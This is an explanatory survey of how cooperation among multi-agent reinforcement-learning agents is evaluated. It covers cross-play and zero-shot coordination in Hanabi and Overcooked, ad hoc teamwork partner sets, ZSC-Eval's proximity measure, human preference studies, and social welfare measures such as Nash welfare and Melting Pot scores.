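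Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues later found that independent PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, can do even better with one changed setting (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, 2025). The algorithm includes a small bonus for acting unpredictably during training. After training, each agent always takes the action its policy gives the highest probability. Raising the weight of the bonus from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score in two-player Hanabi from 15.45 to 24.45, while the self-play score went from 24.51 to 24.48. In the four-player game, the cross-play score rose from 0.31 to 24.10.

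Forkel and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the algorithm, a large enough bonus makes every run converge on the same strategies, which treat symmetrical options alike. In Hanabi, the bonus had little downside.

### What can designers agree on beforehand?

Zero-shot coordination means coordinating with a partner never met in training, when both agents were trained with the same agreed learning method. In Hu and colleagues' version, the designers can agree on an algorithm but have no common labels for a game's actions and observations. They can't agree to pick "lever 3", because that label may refer to a different lever for each of them.

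Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021) defined zero-shot coordination mathematically in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*. Each designer receives the same game with randomly shuffled labels and trains a team using the agreed algorithm. One agent from each team then plays in the original game. Treutlein and colleagues found that Other-Play isn't always the best algorithm for this problem, contrary to Hu and colleagues' informal proof, because several incompatible strategies can tie for the highest Other-Play score.

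Treutlein and colleagues give an example with two levers and two rounds. In each round, the players earn 1 if they choose the same lever and −1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. The levers have no labels to rely on, so the players choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can match again by both repeating their choice or by both switching. If they don't match, they choose at random again. Under either rule, the players earn 2 in total after a first-round match and −1 on average after a mismatch, so they average 0.5 overall. But if one player repeats and the other switches, every first-round match is followed by a mismatch, and the average falls to −0.5. Other-Play scores the two rules equally, and in Treutlein and colleagues' experiments it learned each equally often. They suggest that the same problem may explain some of the gap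 that remained when Hu and colleagues applied Other-Play to SAD.

Treutlein and colleagues then repaired the algorithm by having the designers also agree on a fixed scoring function, such as a neural network with particular random weights. Each designer keeps the tied strategy with the highest score. This is provably optimal in the mathematical problem, but zero-shot coordination was meant to avoid such arbitrary agreements, so Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the problem itself needed changing. Their revised version lets designers share high-level ideas for an algorithm but not random seeds, parameters or code.

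Cross-play tests differ in how much the partners share:

| Partners come from | Same algorithm | Same code and settings |
|---|---|---|
| Different seeds | Yes | Yes |
| Different implementations | Yes | No |
| Different algorithms | No | No |

Pairing different implementations of the same algorithm fits the revised problem best. The problem forbids partners from sharing code and parameters, which they can do if only the seed changes. It does allow them to agree on a method, and pairing different algorithms removes that agreement. The lever game shows how much the agreement matters. An agent that always pulls the 0.9 lever is ideal for zero-shot coordination, but it earns nothing with self-play agents because they all pull other levers. Choosing at random among the other nine levers would earn 0.11 with them.

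### A test across implementations

Most researchers change only the seed, because asking several teams to build the same algorithm independently would be expensive. In August 2026, Wolski and colleagues published the first systematic test of whether this shortcut is good enough.

Wolski and colleagues tested Other-Play in Yokai, a cooperative card game recently proposed as an alternative to Hanabi, using independent PPO as the underlying algorithm. They started with three types of neural network and two weights for the unpredictability bonus, then varied other details, including the learning-rate schedule, the initial weights, the number of hidden layers and the discount on later rewards. They trained each of the resulting 22 implementations with eight seeds, which produced 176 policies. They discarded the 11 implementations with average self-play scores below 5 and paired agents from the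 other 11.

| Partners come from | Average score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The same implementation, different seeds | 4.89 | 4.61 to 5.17 |
| Different implementations | 4.85 | 4.75 to 4.94 |

Sharing an implementation gave the agents no measurable advantage. The first interval is wide enough that the test could have missed a difference of 0.2, but not one as large as the gaps in Hanabi.

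Both figures are cross-play scores, so their closeness doesn't mean that agents did as well with new partners as with their own. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier results for Other-Play in a nine-card version of Yokai, with a self-play score of 6.6 and a cross-play score of 4.8. Changing the seed already lowered the score there, and Wolski and colleagues' result suggests that changing the implementation as well lowers scores only a little more.

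Discarding weak implementations is reasonable, because designers can check self-play scores before their agents meet anyone else's. But half the implementations failed that check, so 4.85 is the expected score only when both designers have run it. The variations also came from one team working through a list of known details. Separate teams might interpret an algorithm's description in ways that the list doesn't cover.

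Wolski and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one game, one base algorithm and one coordination method. Forkel and colleagues' Hanabi experiments give a good reason not to generalise from those results. Changing the weight of the unpredictability bonus made a difference of nine points, and two teams that agreed to use independent PPO could easily choose different weights.

### Partners from other algorithms

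In *Any-Play*, Lucas and Allen (2022) distinguished cross-play within an algorithm from cross-play between algorithms. The cross-algorithm score averages *J*(*i*, *j*) over agents *i* from the algorithm being scored and partners *j* from all the other algorithms in a chosen pool. Lucas and Allen paired 128 Hanabi agents from nine algorithms in almost 41 million games. Five of the algorithms are shown here.

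| Algorithm | Self-play | Same algorithm | Other algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 |
| SAD, card prediction | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 |
| SAD, card prediction, Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 |
| SAD, card prediction, Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 |

Off-Belief Learning has the best score when its agents play with each other and the worst when they play with agents from other algorithms. Its agents interpret a partner's past moves as if a fixed policy, random at first, had chosen them. This leads every training run to the same strategy, so its agents interpret each other's moves correctly, but nothing leads agents trained in other ways to that strategy. SAD agents, by contrast, score higher with other algorithms' agents than with agents from other SAD runs.

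In Any-Play, Lucas and Allen's own method, one agent learns many distinguishable styles of play, and its partner learns to recognise and accommodate them. The version in the table has the highest cross-algorithm score of the nine, despite a below-average self-play score.

Across the nine algorithms, the correlation between same-algorithm and cross-algorithm scores is only 0.24, but it rises to about 0.95 when Off-Belief Learning is left out. Cross-play between seeds of the same algorithm was therefore a good guide to cross-algorithm scores for eight of the algorithms. It was badly wrong for Off-Belief Learning, which scored highest on it, and this is a problem for anyone who uses the score to choose the best algorithm.

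Like an Elo rating, the cross-algorithm score depends on which agents are in the pool, and a large group of similar agents can skew it. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen borrowed from earlier work, 74 used SAD. They therefore ran another test that paired the coordination methods only with agents from three algorithms not designed for zero-shot coordination. Any-Play with card prediction again came first but scored only 7.4 out of 25, while Off-Belief Learning scored 1.0. Off-Belief Learning might score higher with a different pool. In *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* (2025), its agents cooperated better with the paper's new agent, R3D2, than with agents from any of the other baselines.

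Chirra and colleagues found a similar reversal in November 2026. They paired Hanabi agents with two kinds of outside bot, one that learned from records of human games and another, Will-Hanabi, that follows a published set of conventions. They also had language models write Hanabi-playing programs, test them in self-play and revise them. The table includes the programs Claude Fable 5.1 wrote.

| Agent | Other seeds | Bots trained on human games | Will-Hanabi |
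|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO, large bonus | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Off-Belief Learning | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |

The agents with the best cross-play between seeds scored worst with both kinds of bot. When Chirra and colleagues gave Claude a written description of Will-Hanabi's conventions, the score of Claude's programs with that bot rose to 20.25, close to the 21.05 that two copies of the bot earn together. Much of the earlier shortfall therefore came from not knowing the partner's conventions. Agreement among an agent's own seeds cannot supply that knowledge.

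Chirra and colleagues call high cross-play between seeds necessary but not sufficient for zero-shot coordination. *Towards Few-shot Coordination* (2023) argues that it may be unreasonable to expect one algorithm to play Hanabi well with every expert partner from the start, and proposes also measuring how quickly an agent adapts.

### Shared code and shared training

A program for the lever game could break ties by choosing the first lever on its list. Every seed would then choose the same lever, and the cross-play score would be a perfect 1, better than Other-Play's 0.9. If another team's program listed the levers in a different order, the two teams' agents would earn nothing together, and changing the seed would never reveal the problem. Even Wolski and colleagues' test could miss such a convention, because they varied the details of the learning algorithm but not how the game presents its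 cards and actions. Hui, Yu and colleagues (2025) likewise warn in *Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Evolving Games* that agents with the same network architecture may carry implicit knowledge of their partners.

With language models, the shared element may be the text they were trained on. Chirra and colleagues gave each run a fresh workspace and a differently worded prompt, but all runs of a model share the same training. Programs written by different companies' models also worked well together, and the best pairing was GPT-6 Astra with Claude Fable 5.1. These models may still have been trained on much of the same text.

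Chirra and colleagues checked whether the models had memorised solutions by asking them about the six kitchen layouts in Overcooked V2, a cooperative cooking game. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of them, yet its programs had higher cross-play scores on all six than every earlier zero-shot coordination method tested. Memorisation is therefore unlikely to explain the scores, though a shared sense of what is natural may still have helped. People rely on the same thing when they coordinate with strangers, so it is a flaw in the test only if the agent's eventual partners won't share it.

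### Small gaps and hidden clusters

A small gap between self-play and cross-play can also come from agents that play badly with everyone. Hu and colleagues trained a Hanabi agent with a partner that moved at random, and it scored 1.04 in self-play and 1.06 in cross-play. In a version of Yokai with imperfect memory, Other-Play scores 0.0 in both. Forkel and colleagues found that raising the unpredictability bonus closed the gap in Yokai only when the bonus was too large for the agents to learn effectively.

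The failure is less obvious in another of Forkel and colleagues' examples, where two players each choose one of three options. They earn 3 if both choose the first, 3 if both choose the second, 2 if both choose the third and nothing if they differ. With a large bonus, the agents learn to treat the first two options alike and choose between them at random. They match half the time, so they earn 1.5 on average with any partner trained the same way. The gap is zero, but they could have earned 2 by both choosing the third option. Evaluators should therefore report the two scores as well as the gap.

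Averages can also hide which agents work together. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features* (2022) describes agents that formed clusters, coordinating almost as well as in self-play within a cluster but scoring close to zero outside it. If 12 Hanabi agents split into two such clusters of six, scoring 24 inside and 0 outside, their cross-play score would be 10.9. Twelve agents could have the same score if every pair played at a mediocre level. The full table of pair scores shows which case applies, which matters to someone choosing an agent.

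A single agent can also have a large effect on the score. When Hu and colleagues removed the worst of the 12 agents trained with SAD and card prediction, the cross-play score rose from 17.65 to 21.09, which implies that the removed agent averaged only about 0.45 with the others. Reporting that one of the twelve agents fails with every partner is more useful than reporting an average of 17.65.

### Why the error bars are often too small

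Twelve training runs produce a cross-play matrix with 132 off-diagonal entries. These entries aren't independent, because each agent appears in many of them, but researchers commonly calculate the standard error as if they were. Forkel and colleagues point out that this dependence leaves the average unbiased but makes the usual standard error unreliable.

The error can be large. If each pair's score is the sum of two contributions, one from each agent's training run, then with eight runs the usual calculation gives a standard error less than a quarter of the true one. One unlucky run lowers 14 of the 56 entries, but the calculation treats those entries as independent.

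Forkel and colleagues recommend using each run in only one pair. Eight runs then give four independent scores, and the usual standard error formula applies. Wolski and colleagues followed this approach, using each seed once per pairing of implementations. Their scores tended to form several separate groups, which is another reason to train more than a few seeds.

Independent pairs take a lot of computing time, however. A single run of independent PPO for two-player Hanabi took Forkel and colleagues more than 40 hours. Their main Hanabi comparison had only four runs per method in the two-player game, and they went back to the usual calculation, partly to match earlier papers. The reported error of 0.02 on their cross-play score of 24.45 may therefore be too small. A larger error would matter little for the nine-point improvement over the smaller bonus, but it would matter for their claim to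 have beaten the previous record of 24.30.

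## Ad hoc teamwork scores and the choice of partners

Most cross-play tests pair agents that learned by the same method. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent works with unfamiliar teammates without prior coordination or an agreed method. *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams* (Stone, Kaminka and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the problem with a cyclist who is injured in a fall in a park abroad. Several strangers rush to help. They all want the same outcome, but they don't know which of them has a phone or first-aid training, and they don't all speak the same language.

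### Swapping in one teammate

Stone and colleagues compare two agents by putting each of them into the same teams. The evaluator chooses a set of tasks, a partner set (the collection of possible teammates) and a minimum team score, then repeats these steps many times:

1. Draw a task at random.
2. Draw a team at random from the partner set, accepting only teams whose expected score reaches the minimum.
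3. Remove one member of the team at random.
4. Put the first agent in the empty place and record the team's score, then do the same with the second agent.

The agent with the higher total is the better ad hoc teammate for those tasks and that partner set. Both agents may know the partner set in advance, but not which teammates they will get. They can't modify their teammates, since some may be old programs that nobody can update.

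Scoring the whole team gives an agent credit for helping others play better. In one of the paper's examples, two agents take turns pulling levers that pay random amounts. The first agent knows what every lever pays on average, and only it can reach the best one. The second agent always pulls whichever of the other two levers has paid more so far. The first agent may do better to pull one of those two instead of the best lever, so that its partner sees what that lever pays.

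### How partner weights change the ranking

The result also depends on how often the evaluator draws each kind of partner. Suppose two agents, Sprinter and Helper, play the kitchen game Overcooked, where each soup a team serves earns 20 points. Their average scores are:

| | With an expert | With a beginner |
|---|---|---|
| Sprinter | 180 | 10 |
| Helper | 130 | 36 |

If half of the partners are experts, Sprinter averages 95 and Helper 83. If a quarter are experts, Sprinter averages 52.5 and Helper 59.5. Helper has the higher average when experts make up less than about 34% of the partners.

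Something similar may have happened in a Hanabi experiment in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022). Two AI agents and a group of human experts, each with more than 500 hours of practice, played with a range of human partners. Both AI agents outscored the experts overall. The AI agents tended to do better with non-expert partners, but the human experts had a clear lead with expert partners. Each group played few games, so this pattern is uncertain, but the human experts might have scored highest overall if more of the partners had been experts.

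### Scripted and separately trained partners

A scripted partner follows rules written by a programmer, so its behaviour is easy to repeat and explain, but it covers only the styles of play the programmer thought of. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained Hanabi agents with various scripted partners. Most of the agents learned to play well only with partners from their training, although one scripted partner led to a much more general strategy. A test that reuses the training scripts would therefore overstate how well most of these agents cooperate with new partners.

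Separately trained partners are easy to produce in large numbers, but they often share habits with the agent under test. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found in *ZSC-Eval*, a set of evaluation tools published in 2024, that two groups of self-play agents behaved much alike despite coming from different random seeds. If an algorithm trains its agents with one such group and the evaluator tests them with the other, the agents will meet near-copies of their training partners.

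In other games, ordinary agents trained from different seeds differ too much to play well together. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses a game in which four agents start at the centre of a grid and try to reach four different destinations. There are 24 ways to divide the destinations among them. Independent PPO scored 990 in self-play but only 77 when agents from different seeds played together. The paper's method scored 982 in self-play and 957 across seeds. It trains extra partners that lose points for entering certain states, which forces them to find other ways of completing the task.

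The score of 957 still comes from play with partners trained by the same method, so Kang and colleagues also test their agents with partners trained by other methods, with models of human play and with people.

### Overcooked and models of human play

Overcooked became a popular test of cooperation after *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced a simplified version for research. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Carroll and colleagues recorded about 16 games played by pairs of people in each of five kitchens. They split the recordings in half and trained a model on each half to imitate the players' moves. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for people during the test.

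Self-play agents did extremely well with each other, but with the stand-in they struggled to match even an agent that simply imitated human play. Agents trained with the first human model did much better. Carroll and colleagues also trained an agent directly with the stand-in to estimate the best possible score with that partner. Without this reference, a low score could mean that the agent cooperates badly or that the partner plays badly.

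The human models were crude. They sometimes kept walking into each other until a hand-written rule made them move at random, and in two of the kitchens they scored well below average human players. A model of human play also leaves out anything its players didn't do while being recorded. When real people took part, agents trained with a human model again did better in most kitchens, but by a smaller margin.

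Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, then showed that an agent could learn to cooperate with people in Overcooked without recordings of human play. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, trains many self-play agents, saves copies of them at several stages of training, and then trains a new agent with all the copies. Because the early copies are less skilled than the late ones, the new agent practises with partners of different abilities. When paired with people, it scored higher than both self-play agents and agents trained with a human model, and people preferred it as a partner.

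People are the right test partners for an agent that will work with people, but such tests are slow and expensive, and nobody can repeat one exactly. Volunteers from one university or gaming site may also differ from the agent's eventual users.

### How ZSC-Eval generates and selects partners

ZSC-Eval tries to get a wide range of partners without recording people or writing scripts. It gives each partner its own taste for certain events in the game, such as picking up a plate or putting an onion in the pot. The partner's reward at each step is

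game reward + Σ (weight × event),

where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A partner with a large negative weight on picking up plates learns to leave the plates to its teammate. At most three events have a weight other than zero. A teammate that receives only the game reward learns alongside each partner and becomes an approximate best response to it.

The game reward stays in the formula so that partners still have an incentive to serve soup. Wang and colleagues also discard any partner that can't deliver any soup even when paired with its best response. This leaves up to 194 candidates per kitchen, and they select 20 or 30 of them.

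ZSC-Eval selects partners that call for different responses, and these are not always the partners that look most different. One partner may mostly handle onions and another may mostly stand still, but if both neglect the plates, the teammate must fetch them in either case. ZSC-Eval describes the best response to each partner by a list of how often each event occurs. For every pair of lists, it multiplies the entries event by event, adds up the products, and puts the sum in a matrix. The determinant of this matrix measures how varied the selected responses are. In the simplest case, with two lists scaled to length 1 whose products add up to *s*, the determinant is 1 − *s*². It is 1 if the two responses have no events in common and 0 if they are identical.

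An exact copy of a partner has the same best response, so selecting both would make the determinant zero. This protects the score against copies, as clone-invariant ratings do, but it gives an unusual style of play as much weight as a common one. After selecting the partners, Wang and colleagues add earlier, less skilled versions of them.

### Best-response proximity

With partners of such different abilities, a plain average mostly reflects results with the strong ones. ZSC-Eval instead divides an agent's score by the score that the partner's best response earns with the same partner:

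proximity = *J*(agent, partner) / *J*(best response, partner).

Suppose a best response would earn 200 with the expert from the earlier example and 40 with the beginner.

| | Expert | Beginner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response | 200 | 40 | 120 |
| Sprinter's score | 180 | 10 | 95 |
| Helper's score | 130 | 36 | 83 |
| Sprinter's proximity | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.575 |
| Helper's proximity | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.775 |

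Sprinter has the higher average score and Helper the higher average proximity. If both kinds of cook were equally common as partners, Sprinter's teams would serve more soup. Proximity is the better measure of how consistently an agent adapts to its partner, because losing three-quarters of the possible points lowers it by the same amount with any partner. Wang and colleagues used proximity to show that existing algorithms came less close to the best possible result with skilled partners than with moderate ones. Average scores could easily hide this, since teams with skilled partners tend to earn more anyway.

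The ratio depends on what counts as zero. If the game gave every team an extra 200 points, nobody would have a reason to play differently, but Sprinter's average proximity would become 0.91 and Helper's 0.90, which reverses their order. Overcooked has a natural zero, when the team serves nothing, but not every game has one. Proximity also depends on how well the best response was trained. If training finds a response that earns only 150 with the expert, every agent's proximity with that partner rises by a third.

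ZSC-Eval combines the results by dropping the lowest and highest quarters and averaging the rest. This limits the effect of unusual partners, but it can also hide complete failures. With 20 partners, an agent could score zero with five of them without lowering its overall result. Wang and colleagues recommend reporting the spread as well, but their example range also covers only the middle half of the scores.

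### Comparing ZSC-Eval with people

Wang and colleagues tested whether algorithms rank the same with the generated partners as with people. They collected valid data from 145 participants, who each played one-minute rounds with seven agents in two kitchens. They then compared the rankings of five of the algorithms when paired with people and when paired with three kinds of artificial partner. The table gives the rank correlation between the results for each kind of artificial partner and the human results. The last two columns are recalculated from the published ranks without the self-play algorithm, which came last with every kind of partner.

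| Test partners | Ring, all five | Circuit, all five | Ring, four | Circuit, four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Model of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.80 |

ZSC-Eval matched the human rankings at least as well as the alternatives in both kitchens. Scores with self-play partners were misleading in the second kitchen, where they almost reversed the human order of the four stronger algorithms. But with so few algorithms, swapping two neighbours in a ranking changes the correlation by 0.1 or 0.2, and two kitchens are too few to show that ZSC-Eval's advantage holds more generally.

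### A Hanabi test with human-like partners

Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had far more human data than Carroll and colleagues. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, they built test partners for Hanabi from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games played on the website hanab.live.

Imitation alone still produced fragile players. In this version of Hanabi, three mistakes cost the team all its points. When the imitation models played with copies of themselves, they scored zero in 11% and 18% of two-player games, and in 76% and 66% of three-player games. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore trained each model further with reinforcement learning, minimising

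(1 − *λ*) × reinforcement-learning loss + *λ* × distance from the imitation model,

where the distance compares the two models' action probabilities and *λ* sets how much it counts. The finished partners scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of their games.

They also stayed fairly close to human play. The two-player partners predicted a person's exact move 63% of the time, slightly less often than the imitation models. They gave a hint on 45% and 48% of the turns when they could, compared with 47% for people. However, Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the partners in games with people. Everyone in the recordings used a family of strategies called the H-group conventions. Players combine these in many ways, but a beginner who doesn't know them may play quite differently.

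Developers can train on only 3,079 of the recorded games. The test partners stay on a server, so nobody can train against them, and each registered developer gets a single run of 1,000 games. The table gives the first results, in points out of 25.

| Method | Two players, mean | Two players, median | Three players, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning | 21.04 | 22 | – |
| Best response to an imitation model | 19.41 | 20 | 11.89 |
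| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 16 | 11.55 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 19 | 12.87 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 12.76 | 15 | 14.03 |
| Independent PPO in self-play | 10.16 | 14 | 6.34 |
| DeepSeek-R1, with the conventions described | 9.91 | 0 | 14.62 |
| Imitation alone | 2.12 | 0 | 3.31 |
| The test partners with each other | 22.76 | 23 | 20.86 |

Off-Belief Learning used no human data and came first in the two-player game, although it had come last in Lucas and Allen's test, which paired it with other algorithms' agents. Fictitious Co-Play had done well in Overcooked but did not do well here. Other-Play's median is five points above its mean because it usually scores well but sometimes loses all its points.

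Imitation alone predicted people's moves in unseen games better than any other tested method, but had the lowest teamwork score. An agent trained as a best response to an imitation model scored 19.41 when that model learned from the released games and 22.59 when it learned from the full collection, so limited data caused most of the agent's shortfall.

DeepSeek-R1, a general language model, played only 100 games, and its results are a poor guide to newer models such as those Chirra and colleagues tested.

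### When people disagree with the team score

Even a test with real people can miss which partner they prefer if it records only scores. Siu, Peña and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a scripted agent, without telling them which was which. Team scores did not differ significantly with the two agents, but people clearly preferred SmartBot, trusted it more and thought it understood them better.

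Some participants preferred SmartBot despite scoring much less with it. Three people reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, and all three stated the strongest possible preference for SmartBot. One of them had earned 70 points over three games with Other-Play and 35 with SmartBot. Another participant complained that Other-Play ignored hints: "I gave him information and he just throws it away." Experienced players rated Other-Play especially low.

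In a larger follow-up (*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*), Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) asked 241 people to each rate two of eight agents as teammates. Participants earned a dollar for each point in their average score, so they had a reason to care about results. When an agent that moved at random was excluded, the correlation between team score and rating was only 0.20, so scores accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's average score with other algorithms' agents did not correlate significantly with its ratings.

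Agents trained by Off-Belief Learning received some of the highest ratings from people, so the earlier result did not reflect a general dislike of learned agents. People reacted badly when an agent made an obvious mistake, such as discarding a card despite having enough information to tell it was playable. Agents that did this more often had much lower ratings, but the comparison covers only seven agents, which may differ in many other ways.

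Scores and preferences agreed better in Overcooked than in Hanabi, both in Strouse and colleagues' study and in ZSC-Eval's human study. Hanabi players have to trust hints about cards they can't see, which may make a confusing partner more frustrating. Evaluators can ask people about their partners as well as count points. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops standard questionnaires for this, using data from 409 people, 94 of whom played Hanabi with another person and two kinds of AI agent.

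### Could the worst partner replace exploitability?

An evaluator measuring exploitability doesn't have to choose opponents, because the measure always uses the one that is worst for the agent. An evaluator could try the same with partners, reporting an agent's lowest average score with any of them. Carroll and colleagues give a reason to care about bad partners. In their competitive example, an agent that plans for the worst expects 3 points but gets 7 because its human opponent makes a mistake. In their cooperative example, the agent expects 8 points but gets only 1 because its human partner makes a mistake.

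With some partners, every agent scores badly. In one of the standard Overcooked kitchens, neither cook can serve a soup alone, so Sprinter, Helper and a perfect cook would all score zero with a partner who never moves. Allowing such a partner would make every agent's worst-partner score zero, so the evaluator has to restrict the partner set.

Stone and colleagues' minimum score is one such restriction, since it allows only partners who can succeed in some team. But the ranking can depend on where the minimum is set. If it excludes only partners who refuse to cooperate, the beginner is the worst partner for both agents, and Helper wins by 36 to 10. If partners must be able to reach 100 points in some team, the beginner is excluded, and Sprinter wins by 180 to 130.

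Competent partners can also have incompatible conventions, as in the driving game. An agent that always keeps left scores 0 with a driver who keeps right, while one that tosses a coin scores an average of 0.5 with any driver. Tossing a coin therefore gives the highest possible score with the worst partner, even if nine in ten drivers keep left and always keeping left would score 0.9 on average.

Measuring each agent's largest shortfall from a best response would deal with the partner who never moves, because no agent can score with that partner and so none falls short. Sprinter beats Helper on this measure, because its largest shortfall is 30 points (with the beginner) and Helper's is 70 (with the expert). But another partner might cooperate only after seeing a secret sequence of moves. A best response to this partner plays the sequence and scores well, while agents that don't have the sequence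 score nothing. The evaluator must still decide whether such a partner belongs in the set.

Some researchers already train agents with difficult partners. In *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination*, You, Ha and colleagues (2025) repeatedly pair an agent with whichever partner and kitchen gave it the lowest score. They argue that shortfall from the best possible play, which earlier work used for zero-sum games, is the wrong guide for cooperation. Agents trained on the lowest-scoring pairings did better with a model of human play in all five unfamiliar kitchens than agents trained on the pairings with the largest shortfall. However, this is evidence about training rather than evaluation, and the partners were earlier copies of the agent, none of which had learned to obstruct it.

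Which partners to test with depends on where the agent will work. Tests of a restaurant kitchen robot should probably include beginners and leave out saboteurs, but a robot on a public street may well meet people who try to get in its way.

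## Welfare of a whole population as a score

A robot on a public street affects many people besides those it works with, so an evaluator may want to know how well everyone does. In a common-payoff game, the team score already measures this. In a general-sum game, some players can do well while others do badly, so the evaluator needs a rule that turns a list of payoffs into one number. Economists call such a rule a social welfare function.

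### Sum, minimum and product

The simplest rule is to add up all the payoffs, which gives total or utilitarian welfare. Rawlsian welfare, named after the philosopher John Rawls, is the payoff of the worst-off player. Nash welfare multiplies the players' gains over a fallback, which is what each would get if cooperation broke down. If player *i* earns *u*ᵢ and has fallback *d*ᵢ,

Nash welfare = (*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

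Suppose three agents earn 10, 10 and 0 in one group and 6 each in another, and everyone's fallback is 0.

| Payoffs | Total | Worst-off | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 6, 6, 6 | 18 | 6 | 216 |

The unequal group has the higher total, but the equal group does better on the other two measures. Nash welfare is zero whenever anyone earns only the fallback payoff, however much the others earn.

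The choice of fallback can change which group scores higher. If everyone's fallback is −20, the products are 30 × 30 × 20 = 18,000 for the unequal group and 26 × 26 × 26 = 17,576 for the equal one. The formula also stops making sense if players can end up below their fallbacks, because two losses multiply to a positive number.

Adding payoffs assumes that a point is worth the same to every player, and finding the worst-off player assumes that all payoffs are on a common scale. If we multiply the third player's payoffs by 10, the totals become 20 and 72, so the equal group now has the higher total. The same change multiplies both Nash products by 10, so their order doesn't change. Nash welfare therefore doesn't need common units, but someone still has to choose the fallback.

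In a zero-sum game, the total payoff is the same for every outcome, so it can't distinguish good play from bad. The other two measures vary, but they reward even splits rather than skill. If two players divide one point, Nash welfare with a fallback of 0 is 0.25 for a draw and 0 for a win.

The three functions often agree in small games. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of safety tests based on six kinds of two-player game, found that they pick the same best outcomes in 90% of its scenarios and differ only in chicken. In the version of chicken used earlier, each driver gets 0 if both swerve, while if only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. The totals are equal, but the worst-off driver does better when both swerve. Nash welfare, measured from the worst possible payoff of −10, is also higher when both swerve, at 100 compared with 99. Even when the functions agree on the best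 outcome, they may rank the others differently, which matters because agents often fail to reach the best one.

### Harvesting a shared resource

Payoffs at the end of a game also don't show how the group obtained them. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues studied this in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (2017), using a game where agents collect apples. Apples grow back faster when more uncollected apples are nearby, and a patch that loses all its apples stays empty until the game resets. Each agent gains by harvesting quickly, but the group loses if everyone does. Agents can also fire a beam that removes another agent from the game for 25 steps.

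Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number adequately describes such a group. They use four, where *R*ᵢ is the number of apples agent *i* collects, *N* is the number of agents and *T* is the number of steps:

- Efficiency is the total harvest per step, Σ*R*ᵢ / *T*.
- Equality is 1 − ΣΣ|*R*ᵢ − *R*ⱼ| / (2*N*Σ*R*ᵢ), where the double sum covers every pair of agents in both orders.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents collect their apples.
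- Peace is the average number of agents who are not in a time-out.

The equality formula gives 1 for payoffs of 6, 6 and 6, and 0.67 for 10, 10 and 0. It also gives 1 if everyone earns a single point, because it doesn't measure how much the group earns in total. The sustainability score doesn't measure this either. In a 1,000-step game, agents who empty the map at a steady rate in the first 100 steps score about 50, and agents who harvest steadily throughout score about 500. But a group that collects only one apple, near the end, would score close to 1,000.

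The agents' learning showed the value of having several measures. At first they moved at random, apples stayed plentiful, and efficiency was near its peak. After about 900 games, they had become so good at collecting apples that they stripped the map, and efficiency fell to less than half its starting level. From about game 1,500, efficiency and sustainability recovered, eventually rising slightly above their original levels. Peace fell throughout this recovery because the agents had learned to knock each other out of the game, which left fewer of them harvesting at any time and let the apples regrow.

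Efficiency alone barely distinguishes the peaceful beginners from the fighting experts. The harvest also does not depend in a simple way on how peaceful the agents are. Late in training, each agent earned more by using the beam, whatever the others did, but the average payoff was highest when seven agents refrained from using it.

Perolat and colleagues also gave the beam to only one of twelve agents. That agent guarded a territory and harvested it sustainably, while the others generally exhausted the rest of the map. When all the agents had beams, inequality was greater on maps with walled areas that were easy to defend. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time.

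### Focal and background populations in Melting Pot

These measures describe a group that learned together. Melting Pot, a set of tests from DeepMind, also measures how agents perform with agents they did not train with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) divides the players into a focal population, the agents being tested, and a background population of fixed agents. The focal agents can train in the environment without limit, but they never meet the background agents in training.

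The main score is the average payoff of the focal agents. With *m* focal agents,

score = (1/*m*) × Σ *R*ᵢ, summed over focal agents only.

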